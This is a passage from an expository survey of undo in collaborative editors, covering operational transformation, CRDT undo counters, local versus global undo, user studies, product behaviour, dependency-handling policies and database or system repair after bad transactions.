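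Sun and Sun (2009), in *Context-Based Operational Transformation in Distributed Collaborative Editing Systems*, traced the difficulty to how programs chose which operations to transform. Earlier systems used causality, recording which operations a user had already received when issuing a new one. But the program, not the user, creates inverses. Although Ann's undo command comes after Bob's edits, the inverse has to behave as if it came before them.

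An example adapted from their paper shows why this matters. Ann and Bob both start with "ABC". Ann inserts "x" after the "B", at position 3. Bob, who has not seen this, inserts "12" after the "A" and then "3" after the "12". Both copies become "A123BxC", and Ann then undoes her "x". The inverse of her insertion deletes the character at position 3, which was the "x" in "ABxC". If the program gives the inverse the same place in time as Ann's command, it treats Bob's edits as already taken into account and does not adjust the position. It then deletes Bob's "2", which is now at position 3.

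Sun and Sun give every operation a context, the set of original operations already included in the document it was written for. The inverse of Ann's insertion has the context {x}, while the current document contains {x, 12, 3}. The program must therefore transform the inverse against the two operations in the difference, {12, 3}. This moves the deletion to position 6, where the "x" is now. For edits and undos alike, the program may transform two operations against each other only if they have the same context.

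This bookkeeping also lets the program avoid the situations in which C3 and C4 matter. If an operation would have to pass both a deletion and its undo, the program skips the pair, so Bob's "a" stays at position 2 in the second "b" puzzle. To build an inverse, the program transforms the original operation against everything concurrent with it before inverting it, which solves the first puzzle. A fixed order of transformation similarly avoids the situations in which C2 matters, so the developer only has to make sure that the transformations satisfy C1. Sun and Sun had tried to meet the undo conditions within the transformation functions, and reported that the results were intricate and inefficient.

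The method can be slow if the program recalculates the same transformations. By Sun and Sun's formula, if 20 operations all start from the same document, the last one needs 524,287 transformations, or 38 if the program saves recently transformed versions. Even with saved versions, the time for an undo can grow exponentially with the number of operations concurrent with the target. Sun and Sun considered this unimportant in live editing, where that number is small, but it may matter when people edit offline for a day and merge hundreds of changes.

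Cherif and Imine objected that this method avoids the inverse properties instead of satisfying them. They also reported that the transformation functions that Ferrié and colleagues had relied on violated the convergence conditions. They used a constraint solver to search for transformations that satisfy all the properties. For objects with two or four basic operations, the solver found only one solution, in which all operations commute and transformation leaves them unchanged. For objects with six, it found three patterns, two of which included pairs of operations that did not commute.

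This result resembles Dolan's theorem but is narrower in scope. Cherif and Imine assumed a small, fixed set of operations, each with its own distinct inverse, and excluded operations that do nothing. They also ruled out some transformations they considered useless, such as turning an operation into its own inverse. Text editors don't fit these assumptions well, because they have a different insertion for every character and position and often need to turn an operation into one that does nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that selective undo in text is impossible without full commutation.

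### When two people undo the same operation

Suppose Ann and Bob both notice an unwanted sentence and undo its insertion at the same time. REDUCE counts the undos of each operation and treats the operation as undone only if the count is odd. The two requests therefore cancel out, and the sentence stays.

Sun and Sun compare simultaneous undos of the same operation to a lamp with several switches. Two people who press different switches at once may leave the lamp as it was, but either can press again. They also describe an alternative in which the first undo takes effect and later ones do nothing. Their contexts record how many undos an operation has had, but not which were concurrent, so a program that uses them cannot both merge simultaneous undos into one and treat a later undo as a redo. They doubt that supporting both would be worth the extra complexity, and say that usability studies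 are needed to compare the options.

*A Generic Undo Support for State-Based CRDTs* (Yu, Elvinger and Ignat, 2019) provides that combination with a single number for each operation. CRDTs suit this approach because undo doesn't have to calculate new positions. The operation stays in the data, and the program only has to decide whether it takes effect. Earlier researchers used simple counters for this, and Yu and colleagues show how these can go wrong.

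Ann adds an item to a shared list, undoes the addition and then redoes it. Bob receives the addition and undoes it before Ann's undo and redo reach him. A program that counts undos and redos together gets three, an odd number, and removes the item. A program that counts them separately finds two undos and one redo, and also removes it. Yu and colleagues argue that the item should stay, because the two undos had the same purpose and should count as one, and Ann's redo came after her undo had already achieved that purpose.

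They solve this by recording the length of each operation's chain of undos. An ordinary operation has length 0. Undoing it gives length 1, undoing that undo gives length 2, and so on. When copies merge, the program keeps the larger number. The operation is undone if that number is odd and in force if it is even. Ann's redo has length 2 and Bob's undo has length 1, so the result is 2 and the item stays. If both had only pressed undo, each would have produced length 1, and the item would be gone.

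These numbers come from dividing the operations into equivalence classes. All undos of the same addition belong to one class, all undos of those undos belong to the next, and so on. Everything in a class should have the same effect, so the program needs to store only the number of the latest class.

The rule is consistent, but it still involves choosing whose wish prevails. Bob asked to remove the item before he had seen Ann's redo. Her redo overrides his request because her chain is longer, even though he was never asked whether he agreed with it. He can press undo again, which raises the number to 3.

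### Adding undo to an existing CRDT

Yu and colleagues also designed a way to add this kind of undo to existing state-based CRDTs. In a state-based CRDT, copies exchange their data and merge it, and nothing disappears from the underlying structure. A program can split the data into the smallest pieces, those that cannot be built by merging other pieces. Yu and colleagues assume that each operation adds one such piece, and their design stores an undo length with it. To show the current value, the program leaves out every piece with an odd undo length and any piece that depends on one, then merges the rest.

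One example is a set in which users cannot add an item again after it has been removed. Someone adds *a* and *b* and then removes *a*. If the user undoes the removal, *a* returns, which the original design did not allow. If the user instead undoes the addition of *a*, it stays out of the set, as if nobody had ever added it. The original data are the same in both cases, and only the undo lengths differ. These lengths never decrease, so the full state does not return exactly to an earlier one, and the method therefore does not contradict Dolan's theorem.

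Leaving out dependent pieces can undo more than the user chose to undo. Suppose Ann adds 1 to a shared total three times and Bob adds 1 once, making 4. The grow-only counter that Yu and colleagues use stores Ann's contributions as 1, 2 and 3, each including the one before. If Ann undoes her second addition, their rule also leaves out the third, so the total falls to 2 instead of 3. The counters in Dolan's theorem would give 3, because they undo an addition by subtracting it. Generic undo works with the pieces that the original designer chose, which don't always match the changes users see.

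For text, Yu and colleagues use a CRDT that gives each character a permanent identifier. A character is visible if its insertion is in effect and users have undone every deletion of it. If Ann and Bob both delete an "x" and Ann undoes her deletion, the "x" stays hidden, because Bob's deletion alone would have hidden it. If a designer instead treated both deletions as the same operation, either person's undo would bring the character back, even if the other still wanted it deleted.

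Keeping deleted characters hidden in the structure avoids the position problems of the earlier methods. If Ann deletes the "b" and Bob types "a" after it, the hidden "b" keeps its place. When Ann undoes the deletion, the "b" reappears before the "a", with no tie to break. Ann can also restore her text when Bob has typed next to the gap. However, Yu and colleagues did not cover operations that add more than one piece, such as pasting a sentence, which creates many characters.

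### What the proofs cover

The proofs behind these methods are mainly meant to guarantee that all copies reach the same state once they have received the same operations, and that an undone operation no longer has an effect while the others keep theirs. Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the transformation functions that a developer supplies. Sun's formal proofs in 2002 covered the control algorithm, which decides what to transform and in what order. For the transformation functions, he showed that they solved the known puzzles, but there may be others that nobody has found. Sun and Sun later pointed to counterexamples for several published functions.

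Even when every assumption holds, an undo may leave text that makes no sense. Suppose Ann pastes the misspelled word "recieve" into a sentence, and Bob corrects it by deleting "ie" and typing "ei". Ann then undoes her paste. If the program removes everything Ann inserted and keeps everything Bob inserted, the sentence is left with a stray "ei", even though all copies match, Ann's paste has no remaining effect, and Bob's insertion is intact. DistEdit would report a conflict if it had recorded the paste as a single string. Ann would keep the unwanted word, but she would at least learn that someone had edited it.

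Papers on operational transformation often state that an algorithm preserves users' intentions. Ferrié and colleagues, for example, describe C3 and C4 as necessary and sufficient for this. By intention they mean an operation's effect on the document, such as doubling the "f" in "efect", and not the reason for the edit. Bob intended to correct a word, but the program recorded only that he deleted two letters and inserted two others.

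An edit can also depend on another in a way that their positions don't reveal. Prakash and Knister describe a user who changes the abstract of a paper and a colleague who reads it and then edits a later section to match. The two edits are pages apart, so DistEdit's rules for text find no conflict, and the first user can undo the change to the abstract. The later section then no longer matches the abstract. A developer could define such edits as conflicting, but the program would need a record of what the colleague had read and why it mattered. Prakash and Knister preferred to allow the undo, since the first user could restore the old abstract by hand anyway.

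## What do users expect undo to do, and what do products do?

An editor that can undo any operation still needs a rule for which one to undo when Ann presses the button without selecting one. The usual choice is between local undo, which reverses her own last operation, and global undo, which reverses the last operation by anyone. The arguments for each mostly depend on how much users know about each other's work.

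DistEdit offered both global and local undo, so Prakash and Knister could compare them. Global undo often confused people because a user did not normally know what the group's last action was, and it might have happened in a part of the document that she wasn't looking at. If two people acted at the same moment, neither action was clearly the last. Prakash and Knister also expected local undo to make people more willing to experiment. People may hesitate to change a shared document because the work isn't only theirs, and it helps to know that they can undo their own changes without disturbing anyone else's text.

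Stewen and Kleppmann add that global undo lets several people undo overlapping sets of operations at once, which can leave the document in a confusing state.

The argument for global undo is that members of a group share responsibility for mistakes as well as for the work. Choudhary and Dewan required that users be able to undo each other's commands, just as they can carry out commands for each other. Under strict local undo, if Bob makes a mistake and goes home, Ann has to fix it by hand.

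DistEdit's users found global undo predictable in two situations: when the whole group wanted to return to a known earlier state and discard all later changes, whoever made them, and when everyone was looking at the same part of the document and making one change at a time. DistEdit has a lockstep mode for the second situation, which synchronises everyone's view and makes a user take the floor before editing. Prakash and Knister suggested that a single undo button might be enough if it acted globally in lockstep mode and locally the rest of the time. They based both the findings and the suggestion on preliminary use of their own tool.

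### What the user studies found

The most detailed evidence comes from virtual reality. Rasch, Perzl and colleagues (2024), in *Just Undo It*, asked 32 people, working in 16 pairs, to stack blocks into the tallest tower they could manage in four minutes. Each pair did this eight times. In half of the rounds the partners built one tower together, and in the other half each built a separate tower, with a transparent wall between them. They tried four versions of undo in each arrangement:

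- **No undo.**
- **Individual undo** stepped back through the user's own moves, like local undo.
- **World undo** stepped back through both partners' moves, like global undo.
- **Selective undo** reversed the moves of one block that the user pointed at. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term.

When partners built separate towers, participants felt that they and their partner disturbed each other more with world undo than with any other version. They also enjoyed world undo less than individual undo and were less keen to use it again. One complained that the other player was "constantly undermining my efforts with their undo". Another felt uncomfortable undoing a mistake because it would interrupt the other person. When partners shared a tower, the disturbance ratings did not differ between versions, and participants showed no significant preference between individual and world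 undo.

World undo also made partners feel closer. They scored 4.48 on a standard measure of closeness, against 3.62 to 3.73 with the other versions. But this difference, too, appeared only when partners built separate towers, where each partner's undo kept moving the other's blocks. People may feel more connected to someone who keeps interfering with their work, even if they don't find the interference useful.

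Individual and world undo both made the task less demanding. Workload was about 34 out of 100 with individual undo and 35 with world undo, compared with 40 without undo and 42 with selective undo. With selective undo, participants found it slow to restore blocks one by one and had to remember the right order. One wrote that undoing a single cube at a time "didn't help or made it worse". This is weak evidence against selective undo in documents, because the blocks in a tower rest on one another, while many edits to a document are independent. World undo led to taller towers than selective undo (3.38 metres against 2.82), but no type of undo led to significantly taller towers than having none.

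The study supports local undo for people who work separately, and is consistent with experience with DistEdit that global undo is more acceptable when a group works closely together. However, the partners shared a virtual room and could talk throughout. Someone undoing a change in a document may be unable to ask a colleague who made an edit last week.

People sharing a large interactive whiteboard seem to expect yet another behavior, regional undo, which reverses the latest change in one area of the board. Seifried and colleagues, cited by Rasch and colleagues, studied undo in this setting, and Rendl's *Regionales Undo/Redo für Multi-User-Anwendungen auf großen interaktiven Oberflächen* found that users mostly expected the regional kind. It is hard to tell which area the user means. MI Lab, the research group behind this work, describes grouping nearby items into clusters and picking the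 cluster closest to the tool palette where the user pressed undo. The group also tried dividing the board into workspaces and using each person's field of view. Users liked the field of view best, and clustering produced the most errors.

Someone at a whiteboard can see who is drawing in the area in front of them, so the area is a fair guide to whose work they want to undo. But in an online document, Bob may have made the latest change to Ann's paragraph while she was away, and regional undo would reverse his change. The preference for field of view still supports one argument for local undo, that people want undo to affect something they can see.

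*An Empirical Evaluation of Undo Mechanisms*, by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore (2006), is about how much else undo should remove along with the change a user selects. Suppose someone draws a circle, enlarges it and then writes a caption elsewhere. Linear undo can't remove the circle without also removing the caption. The script model removes the circle but leaves the enlargement with nothing to act on. Cascading undo removes the circle and the enlargement but keeps the caption. In *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, Cass and Fernandes had earlier proposed a way to record which commands depend on which, so that a program could perform cascading undo.

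When Cass, Fernandes and Polidore asked people to undo something without telling them how, participants tended to undo the actions that depended on it as well, as cascading undo does. They preferred this to linear undo and the script model. The study covered only one application, and none of the three models depends on who performed each action. Users may be happy to lose their enlargement of a circle when they undo drawing it, but that doesn't mean Bob would accept losing an afternoon's work because it depended on something Ann no longer wants.

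### One rectangle in six products

Stewen and Kleppmann tested undo and redo in Google Sheets, Google Slides, Microsoft Excel Online, Microsoft PowerPoint Online, the design tool Figma and the online whiteboard Miro. In the main test, user A paints a black rectangle red, user B paints it green, and A presses undo and then redo. In the spreadsheets, the users change the value of a single cell instead.

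| Rule | After A's undo | After A's redo | Products that followed it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global undo | Red | Green | None |
| Local undo | Black | Green | Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online, Figma |
| Another user's change blocks undo | Still green | Not applicable | Miro |

Both local and global undo erase the green that B painted. Under Prakash and Knister's counterfactual definition, A's undo should leave the rectangle green, because B would have painted it green even without A's change. Five of the six products instead restore the colour from before A's change.

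Miro refuses the undo, so the green stays. The drawback is that A can no longer undo her change once anyone else has changed the same property. Users of DistEdit had already found refusals frustrating when they couldn't see the reason.

Stewen and Kleppmann prefer the mainstream behaviour because they believe it is closer to what users expect. But they surveyed what designers chose and did not ask users. Many users may never have encountered this case, because it arises only when two people change the same property and the first then presses undo.

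The redo column illustrates a second principle, undo-redo neutrality, for which Stewen and Kleppmann cite a description of Figma's multiplayer system. If a user presses undo *n* times and then redo *n* times, the document should return to its state before the first undo. People often undo to look at an older version, then redo to get back to the current one without changing anything.

In the rectangle example, redo must therefore bring back green. If redo simply repeated A's own command, it would paint the rectangle red, and A would have erased B's choice just by undoing to look at an earlier state and then redoing. Neutrality preserves B's choice only if A redoes. If she stops after the undo, the rectangle stays black.

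### How RestoreOp gives this behaviour

Stewen and Kleppmann's register, which handles undo by pointing back into the history, follows both principles. They call an ordinary change a SetOp and an undo or redo a RestoreOp. The operation that a RestoreOp points to is its anchor. The rectangle's history looks like this:

| Step | Operation | Anchor | Resulting colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial SetOp | None | Black |
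| 2 | A's SetOp | None | Red |
| 3 | B's SetOp | None | Green |
| 4 | A's undo, a RestoreOp | Step 2 | Black, as before step 2 |
| 5 | A's redo, a RestoreOp | Step 4 | Green, as before step 4 |

Each user's copy keeps an undo stack and a redo stack, which hold only that user's operations and determine which anchor to use. When A sets a colour, the program pushes the SetOp onto her undo stack and empties her redo stack. When she presses undo, the program takes the top SetOp off the undo stack, creates a RestoreOp that points to it, and puts the RestoreOp on the redo stack. When she presses redo, the program takes that RestoreOp off the redo stack, creates a second RestoreOp that points to the first, and returns the original SetOp to the undo stack.

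When a new change empties the redo stack, A can no longer redo what she had just undone. The text editor Vim avoids this by keeping the alternatives in a tree, but users then have to navigate it, so Stewen and Kleppmann follow the more common practice of emptying the stack.

If A and B choose different colours at the same time, the register keeps both until someone picks one. If A then picks blue and undoes that choice, the RestoreOp restores both earlier values, because the SetOp for blue replaced two values and the RestoreOp follows the links back to each. Yjs, a popular library for building collaborative editors, keeps only one of two simultaneous values, so its undo cannot recover the other.

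Because every undo and redo becomes part of the shared history, a program can rebuild the stacks when a user reopens the document. If the program saves the result for each RestoreOp, the time it takes to search the history for the current value does not grow as users keep alternating between undo and redo.

The result is less comfortable if B presses undo at step 5 instead of A pressing redo. The rectangle is black after A's undo. B's undo then turns it red, because it was red just before B painted it green. Stewen and Kleppmann give this as the correct result under local undo, yet both users have undone their changes and the rectangle has the colour that A rejected. If B had gone first, his undo would have restored red and A's would then have restored black. The result therefore depends on the order of the undos, which Prakash and Knister's definition was meant to prevent.

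The example also shows why Stewen and Kleppmann did not use the per-operation counter found in many CRDT designs. With such a counter, A's undo would have to hide both the red and the green to reach black. B's undo would then have to make A's red visible again, so undoing one person's operation would in effect redo another's.

### Undo in editing libraries

Developers often get their undo behaviour from a library. SageMathCloud, an online service for mathematical work, began with the undo built into CodeMirror, its text-editing component. If a user pressed undo just after a colleague had typed something, it removed the colleague's text. SageMathCloud (2016) announced a replacement that reverses only the changes the user has made in the current session. The new version also covered a whole Jupyter notebook, where undo had previously worked within one cell at a time.

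Yjs still used global undo by default when Stewen and Kleppmann tested it in 2024. Developers could limit undo to changes from a chosen source, but it stopped working once a change arrived from another source. Undo in Yjs then behaved more like Miro's than Google's.

Loro, another CRDT library, provides local undo. The argument for this choice in its documentation, as of December 2025, is much the same as the one Stewen and Kleppmann make with their example of two rectangles on a slide deck. Loro's undo manager tracks only one participant, so it cannot be used to remove someone else's changes.

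Loro's developers set three conditions for its undo: it must not remove text that another person inserted, redo after undo must return to the original state, and undo must return to the previous version if nobody else is editing. The second condition is undo-redo neutrality. The first would also keep undo from removing the stray "ei" left over from Bob's spelling correction.

Loro also combines edits made within one second into a single undo step by default, and a developer can group a longer series by hand. If someone else's conflicting change arrives in the middle of such a group, the group may end early, and Ann may have to press undo twice for what she thinks of as one action.

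### A history of what each user has seen

Local undo assumes that a user knows only about her own changes, while global undo assumes that she knows about everyone's. Choudhary and Dewan took a middle position in Suite, a system in which users can decide when to share their edits. A user's history contains her own commands and any of other people's commands whose results the system has shown her. Undo reverses the last command in that history, whoever issued it, for her and everyone else who has it.

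Under this rule, the result for the rectangle depends on whether B's change has reached A. If A's screen already shows B's green, her undo removes the green and leaves red. If the green hasn't arrived, the last entry in her history is her own red, so her undo returns the rectangle to black. On B's copy, which has both commands, the system steps back past the green, skips the red and restores the green, so the rectangle stays green. The two copies now differ, but Suite allows this because users need not share everything at once.

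Choudhary and Dewan give the example of a shared budget. One user enters 700 for travel but does not share it yet, so a colleague's screen still shows 0 and her history does not contain the edit. The first user then shares the entry with the Transmit command. The colleague now sees 700, and Transmit appears in both histories, but the command that entered the number remains only in the first user's. Either user can undo Transmit, which returns the colleague's field to 0 but leaves the 700 in place as the first user's private draft. Undo can therefore reverse the sharing of a change without reversing the change itself.

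This rule avoids one surprise of global undo, because Ann can't remove a command whose result never reached her. But a change may reach her screen without her noticing it, and she can still remove Bob's work when she meant to remove her own. Choudhary and Dewan also left open how a user's permission to edit the data should determine her right to undo a command.

### "Exppensive"

Undo is also complicated in text because two people can change parts of the same word. Wilm (2019) gave an example in a discussion about editing at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. User 1 writes "The fish are exppensive", and user 2 deletes the extra "p". User 1 then undoes the latest change. The editor could forbid the undo because it interferes with user 2's correction, or it could delete the whole corrected word, leaving "The fish are".

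Deleting the word fits the counterfactual definition, since without user 1's word there would have been no "p" to delete. It also leaves no stray text, because user 2 only removed a letter. But user 1 may be surprised to lose a correctly spelled word, and user 2, who has just corrected it, may be annoyed.

Wilm argued that there should be no general standard for how undo works, because the right choice depends on the kinds of users and texts. He thought the decision should be made close to the people who run the website. He wanted browsers to leave undo to each editor's JavaScript code, and he warned that editors would otherwise keep ignoring or overriding the browser's version.

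### Why picking an earlier change is still rare

Local undo, a simple form of selective undo, is common. Far fewer editors let a user choose a change made yesterday from a list and remove only that change. Yu wrote in 2016 that collaborative editors offered no practical support for this after nearly three decades of research. In Google Drive, for example, users could undo only their own operations, starting with the latest.

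*Undoing Any Operation in Collaborative Graphics Editing Systems* (Chen and Sun, 2001) had already described GRACE, a working research editor in which users could undo any operation at any time, so a lack of algorithms was not the main obstacle. According to Yu, a usable editor needs more than this. It must undo a pasted paragraph as one change, whereas most research systems worked one character or one line at a time. It must handle dependencies, so that removing a misspelled word doesn't leave the correction behind. Users also need a convenient way to find the operation they want, and ordinary undo must remain effortless, with a sensible default.

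Yu built Wyde, an Emacs extension, to meet these requirements. It lists past operations with some of the surrounding text, and the user can filter the list by author, document region or search pattern. As the user moves through the list, the cursor jumps to the matching place in the document. A user who doesn't choose anything gets the usual undo, which skips other people's operations.

The person who built Wyde's selective undo wrote the paper about Wyde in Wyde and recorded his own use. He performed more than 8,000 editing operations and just over 200 undos, but only a handful of those undos reached back more than ten operations. He used selective undo somewhat more when revising than when writing new text. He was working alone, so the main reason for selective undo was absent, and he admitted that he was not yet used to the feature. This is too little data to measure demand, but it suggests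 that even he usually wanted to reverse something he had just done. The history file, which kept every operation, was about 1.9 megabytes, roughly 40 times the size of the document.

Some commercial software has since added partial support for selective undo. CKEditor, a text editor that developers build into websites, has an undo command that can reverse an earlier batch of changes, such as those made by a selected user. Its documentation gives image uploads as one use, because the user can keep typing until the editor deals with the upload. But the standard toolbar has only undo and redo buttons, so for Ann to choose an old change, a developer would have to build the list she chooses from.

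In June 2026, the web page of Yu's research group at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, still described undo in Google Docs and similar editors as "very limited". The group has a competing system, so it is not neutral, but its complaint is consistent with Stewen and Kleppmann's 2024 finding that, in the products they tested, the undo button either takes back the user's own last change or does nothing.

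## What should happen to later work that depended on the undone change?

In Prakash and Knister's example of the abstract and the later section, one edit relies on the other even though no two operations conflict. Suppose the paper being edited describes an editing tool. Ann changes the abstract to claim that the tool works for drawings as well as text, and in the same edit she shortens the opening sentence. Bob reads the new abstract and, in the discussion ten pages later, adds a paragraph on drawings. Ann then learns that the tool fails on drawings and undoes her change.

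The program can restore the old abstract exactly, because Bob never touched it. The result also satisfies the counterfactual definition, since every operation except Ann's is still in effect. But the paper now discusses a use that the abstract doesn't mention and that doesn't work, and Bob may not know that the reason for his paragraph is gone.

### How a later edit can depend on an earlier one

An edit can depend on an earlier one through overlap, structure or reading. Two edits overlap if they change the same characters or the same attribute, as when Ann sets a circle's radius and Bob later sets it to 4. A program can detect overlap by comparing the two operations. But overlap doesn't prove that Bob relied on Ann's change, because he may have wanted a radius of 4 regardless of the circle's previous size.

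Structural dependence means that a later operation needs something an earlier one created, as when Bob resizes a circle that Ann drew. Wyde, the Emacs extension that Yu built, records which operations each operation was built on, and shows an operation's effect in the document only if all of those are also showing. When a user undoes the insertion of a misspelled word, the correction therefore disappears too. Wyde hides the correction instead of deleting it, so redoing the insertion brings back the word with its correction.

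In the abstract example, Bob's edit depended on Ann's only because he read hers, and the two operations don't record that. A program could log which pages Bob's screen displayed, but not whether he read them or whether they influenced him. He might have opened the first page only to fix a comma. Dependencies are easier to track in databases and agent systems, because a program has to request the data it uses and the system can log each request.

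### Five policies for Bob's paragraph

When a program knows about a dependence, or someone points it out, there are five main ways to handle the undo:

| Policy | The abstract | Bob's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keeps Ann's change | Stays |
| Cascade | Returns to the old text | Disappears |
| Undo what can be undone | Regains its old opening, but still mentions drawings | Stays |
| Remove only the chosen change | Returns to the old text | Stays, though its basis has gone |
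| Re-execute later work | Returns to the old text | Becomes what Bob would have written after reading the old abstract |

Refusing the undo keeps Bob's work intact and creates no new mismatch between the abstract and the discussion, but it leaves a false claim in the paper after the person who wrote it has tried to withdraw it. If reading a change counts as depending on it, refusal would also make almost any change permanent once a colleague had seen it and continued working.

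Cascading undo removes everything that depended on the withdrawn claim. This is close to what participants did in the study by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore, although they weren't giving up a colleague's work. Here, Ann's request deletes Bob's paragraph and anything other people based on it. It can also delete too much, because a paragraph prompted by the abstract may contain points that are true regardless of the abstract.

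Prakash and Knister considered a version of cascading undo in which the program would list all the conflicting operations and let the user choose whether to undo them together with the selected one. The user could undo and redo the whole set several times while the program highlighted the affected regions. They thought this more powerful than DistEdit's approach of reporting a conflict and moving on, but they didn't build it, and they said that how to present the choice was unexplored. A preview like this would show Ann what work Bob could lose, but the program wouldn't ask Bob whether he agreed.

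Undoing only what can be undone gives Ann part of what she asked for without disturbing anyone. This suits a change made of separate pieces, such as a search-and-replace across a long document, where most of the replacements may be untouched. It works badly for the abstract, where it reverses the harmless change to the opening sentence but leaves the false claim in place because Bob used it.

If the program removes only the chosen change, Ann gets exactly what she asked for and Bob loses nothing. Prakash and Knister preferred this result for the abstract. However, it leaves an inconsistency that may go unnoticed. If the program had recorded that Bob's paragraph depended on the undone change, it could at least mark the paragraph for review, which makes this policy much safer.

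Re-execution is the only one of the five options that estimates what Bob would have done without the undone change. It could produce a discussion section that matches the old abstract and keeps Bob's other points. But a person or program has to redo the work, and the new text may need as much checking as the original did.

### Undo as an intention

Mancini and colleagues explain that Abowd and Dix distinguish undo as a system function from undo as a user's intention to recover a past situation. Any of the system's functions may serve that intention. To restore an old sentence, Ann can press a button, retype it or paste it from an email.

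The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, makes a related distinction between backward and forward error recovery. In forward recovery, the user accepts the current state and works from there towards the desired one. This is the only option for someone whose sneeze knocks down a house of cards. Retyping an old sentence is also forward recovery, although the result looks the same as undo.

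Abowd and Dix's principle is that a system should not block an undo that ordinary editing could achieve, so the system should not refuse Ann's undo in the abstract. If it did, she could still type the old sentence back in, but she might misremember the wording.

The principle doesn't settle what should happen to Bob's paragraph. Ann could delete it by hand if she has permission to edit the discussion, so the principle allows both cascading undo and removing only her own change. But it does suggest that undo should not let her delete text in a section she has no right to edit. The principle is also weaker in practice for large changes. Ann could in theory reverse 300 scattered edits by hand, but if the program doesn't let her undo them all at once, it has prevented the undo for most purposes.

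Dix later suggested that design should focus on helping users undo changes themselves. For Ann, the system could show the old abstract, list later edits by people who had read the new one, and make it easy to send Bob a note.

### Undo as a change to the present state

Edwards and Petricek (2025) built Baseline, an experimental platform that brings version control to structured data such as lists and tables. It detects structural dependence by trying to move a later operation to a point before an earlier one without changing what the later operation does. If this step, called retraction, fails, the later operation depends on the earlier one.

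In one Baseline example, each task on a to-do list has one assignee, and one task belongs to Jack. Ann changes the format so that a task can have several assignees, which turns "Jack" into a list with one name. Bob then changes "Jack" to "Jacque" and adds Tom. Baseline can retract the name change, because it makes sense in the old format too. It can't retract the addition of Tom, because the old format has no list to add him to. A rule that treated every later edit to the assignees as dependent would not distinguish between these two edits.

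The same test helps when people copy a change from one version of a document to another. A user can't transfer only the addition of Tom to a version in the old format, but Baseline can transfer it along with the operations it depends on, including Ann's change of format. Cascading undo follows dependencies in the opposite direction, removing an operation along with everything that depends on it.

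Baseline handles undo much as operational transformation does. It adjusts the inverse of the chosen operation to account for all later operations, then applies it to the current document as a new edit. Later operations take priority where they conflict with the inverse, so undoing an old value has no effect if someone has since written a new one. In the painted rectangle example, B's green would survive A's undo, whereas Google Slides and Figma restored the black. The calculation also produces the counterfactual history, though Baseline doesn't use it.

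Edwards and Petricek treat their rules as axioms and write that "there is no objective answer" to whether a rule preserves the intention behind an operation. For example, when someone deletes Jack from the multiple-assignee version of the to-do list, the researchers who posed the problem wanted the field in the single-assignee version to become empty. Baseline instead does not carry the deletion back, and the two versions stop sharing changes to that name. Edwards and Petricek concede that an empty field might be better. Their implementation is also incomplete, because the number of rules has grown with the number of operations.

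### Databases before and after commit

Baseline's test would find no dependence between the abstract and Bob's paragraph, because he could have typed the same words before Ann's edit. Databases can detect some dependence of this kind because they can record what each program reads.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit. It ends by committing, which makes its changes permanent, or by aborting, which cancels them. Suppose Bob's transaction reads a number that Ann's has written but not yet committed. If hers then aborts, his has used a number that was cancelled. To keep work based on that number from becoming permanent, a database can keep its history recoverable, which means that no transaction commits until every transaction whose data it read has committed. Bob's transaction then has to wait for Ann's. If hers aborts, the database aborts his as well,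 which is called a cascading abort.

A cascade does little harm at this stage because Bob's transaction hasn't finished, nobody has told him it succeeded, and the program can run it again. Many databases prevent cascades by hiding changes until they commit. Prakash and Knister note that editors can't rely on this protection, since a user can undo an edit at any time, even after others have seen it.

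As Liu and Hao explain, traditional database recovery never undoes a committed transaction, even though it may be the work of an attacker. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) describes how to repair a database in that situation. The method removes the bad transactions and every good transaction that read data from a bad one, directly or through other transactions, and keeps the rest. It also works for honest mistakes.

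Consider a small event budget. It starts with 100 for travel and 50 for food. The stored total is 140, because nobody has recalculated it since the food budget went up by 10. The reserve is 14, and the venue is Hall A. Five transactions then commit:

| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Depends on T1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Ann enters the wrong travel cost | Nothing | Travel = 700 | It is the mistake |
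| T2: Bob recalculates the total | Travel, food | Total = 750 | Yes, directly |
| T3: Ann moves the event | Nothing | Venue = Hall B | No |
| T4: Bob sets the reserve to a tenth of the total | Total | Reserve = 75 | Yes, through T2 |
| T5: Cara sets a fixed reserve | Nothing | Reserve = 60 | No |

Restoring the database to its state before T1 would remove the mistake, but it would also move the event back to Hall A and discard Cara's reserve. Repair by dependency removes only T1, T2 and T4, which returns travel to 100 and the total to 140. The venue stays Hall B, and the reserve stays 60 because T5 wrote it last and did not depend on the mistake.

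The total of 140 is still wrong because Bob's recalculation is gone. If the program runs T2 again with the correct travel cost, the total becomes 150. T4 should also run again, but in its original place before T5. If the program ran it at the end, it would set the reserve to 15 and overwrite Cara's 60.

Yu, Zang and Liu warn in *Defensive Execution of Transactional Processes against Attacks* that rolling back and re-running legitimate transactions can slow a system so much that it becomes unavailable. An attacker might therefore do more damage through the repair than through the original transaction.

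Removing every dependent transaction can also discard more work than necessary. Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000), in *Rewriting histories*, describe an algorithm that reorders the recorded history so that unaffected good transactions come first, followed by the bad and affected ones. Further techniques then save some of the affected transactions, so the method keeps more good work than a dependency graph alone can. For example, suppose Cara had added 5 to the reserve, taking it from 75 to 80. Her transaction read a number derived from Ann's mistake, so the dependency rule would remove it. But adding 5 has the same effect before or after Bob's change, so the program could keep Cara's addition and remove Bob's change, leaving a reserve of 19.

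The rule can also miss a real dependence. The database records that T5 read nothing, but Cara may have seen the reserve of 75 on her screen and chosen 60 because 75 looked too high. If she had seen 14, she might not have changed it. In that case, as with Bob's paragraph, the information passed through a person and left no trace in the log.

### Re-running only what changed

Retro extends this kind of repair from databases to a whole computer. Kim, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010) as a way to repair a Linux machine after a break-in while keeping legitimate users' later work. During normal use, Retro records which programs ran and what they read and wrote. When an administrator identifies the attacker's action, Retro rolls back that action's direct effects and then re-runs the legitimate actions those effects influenced.

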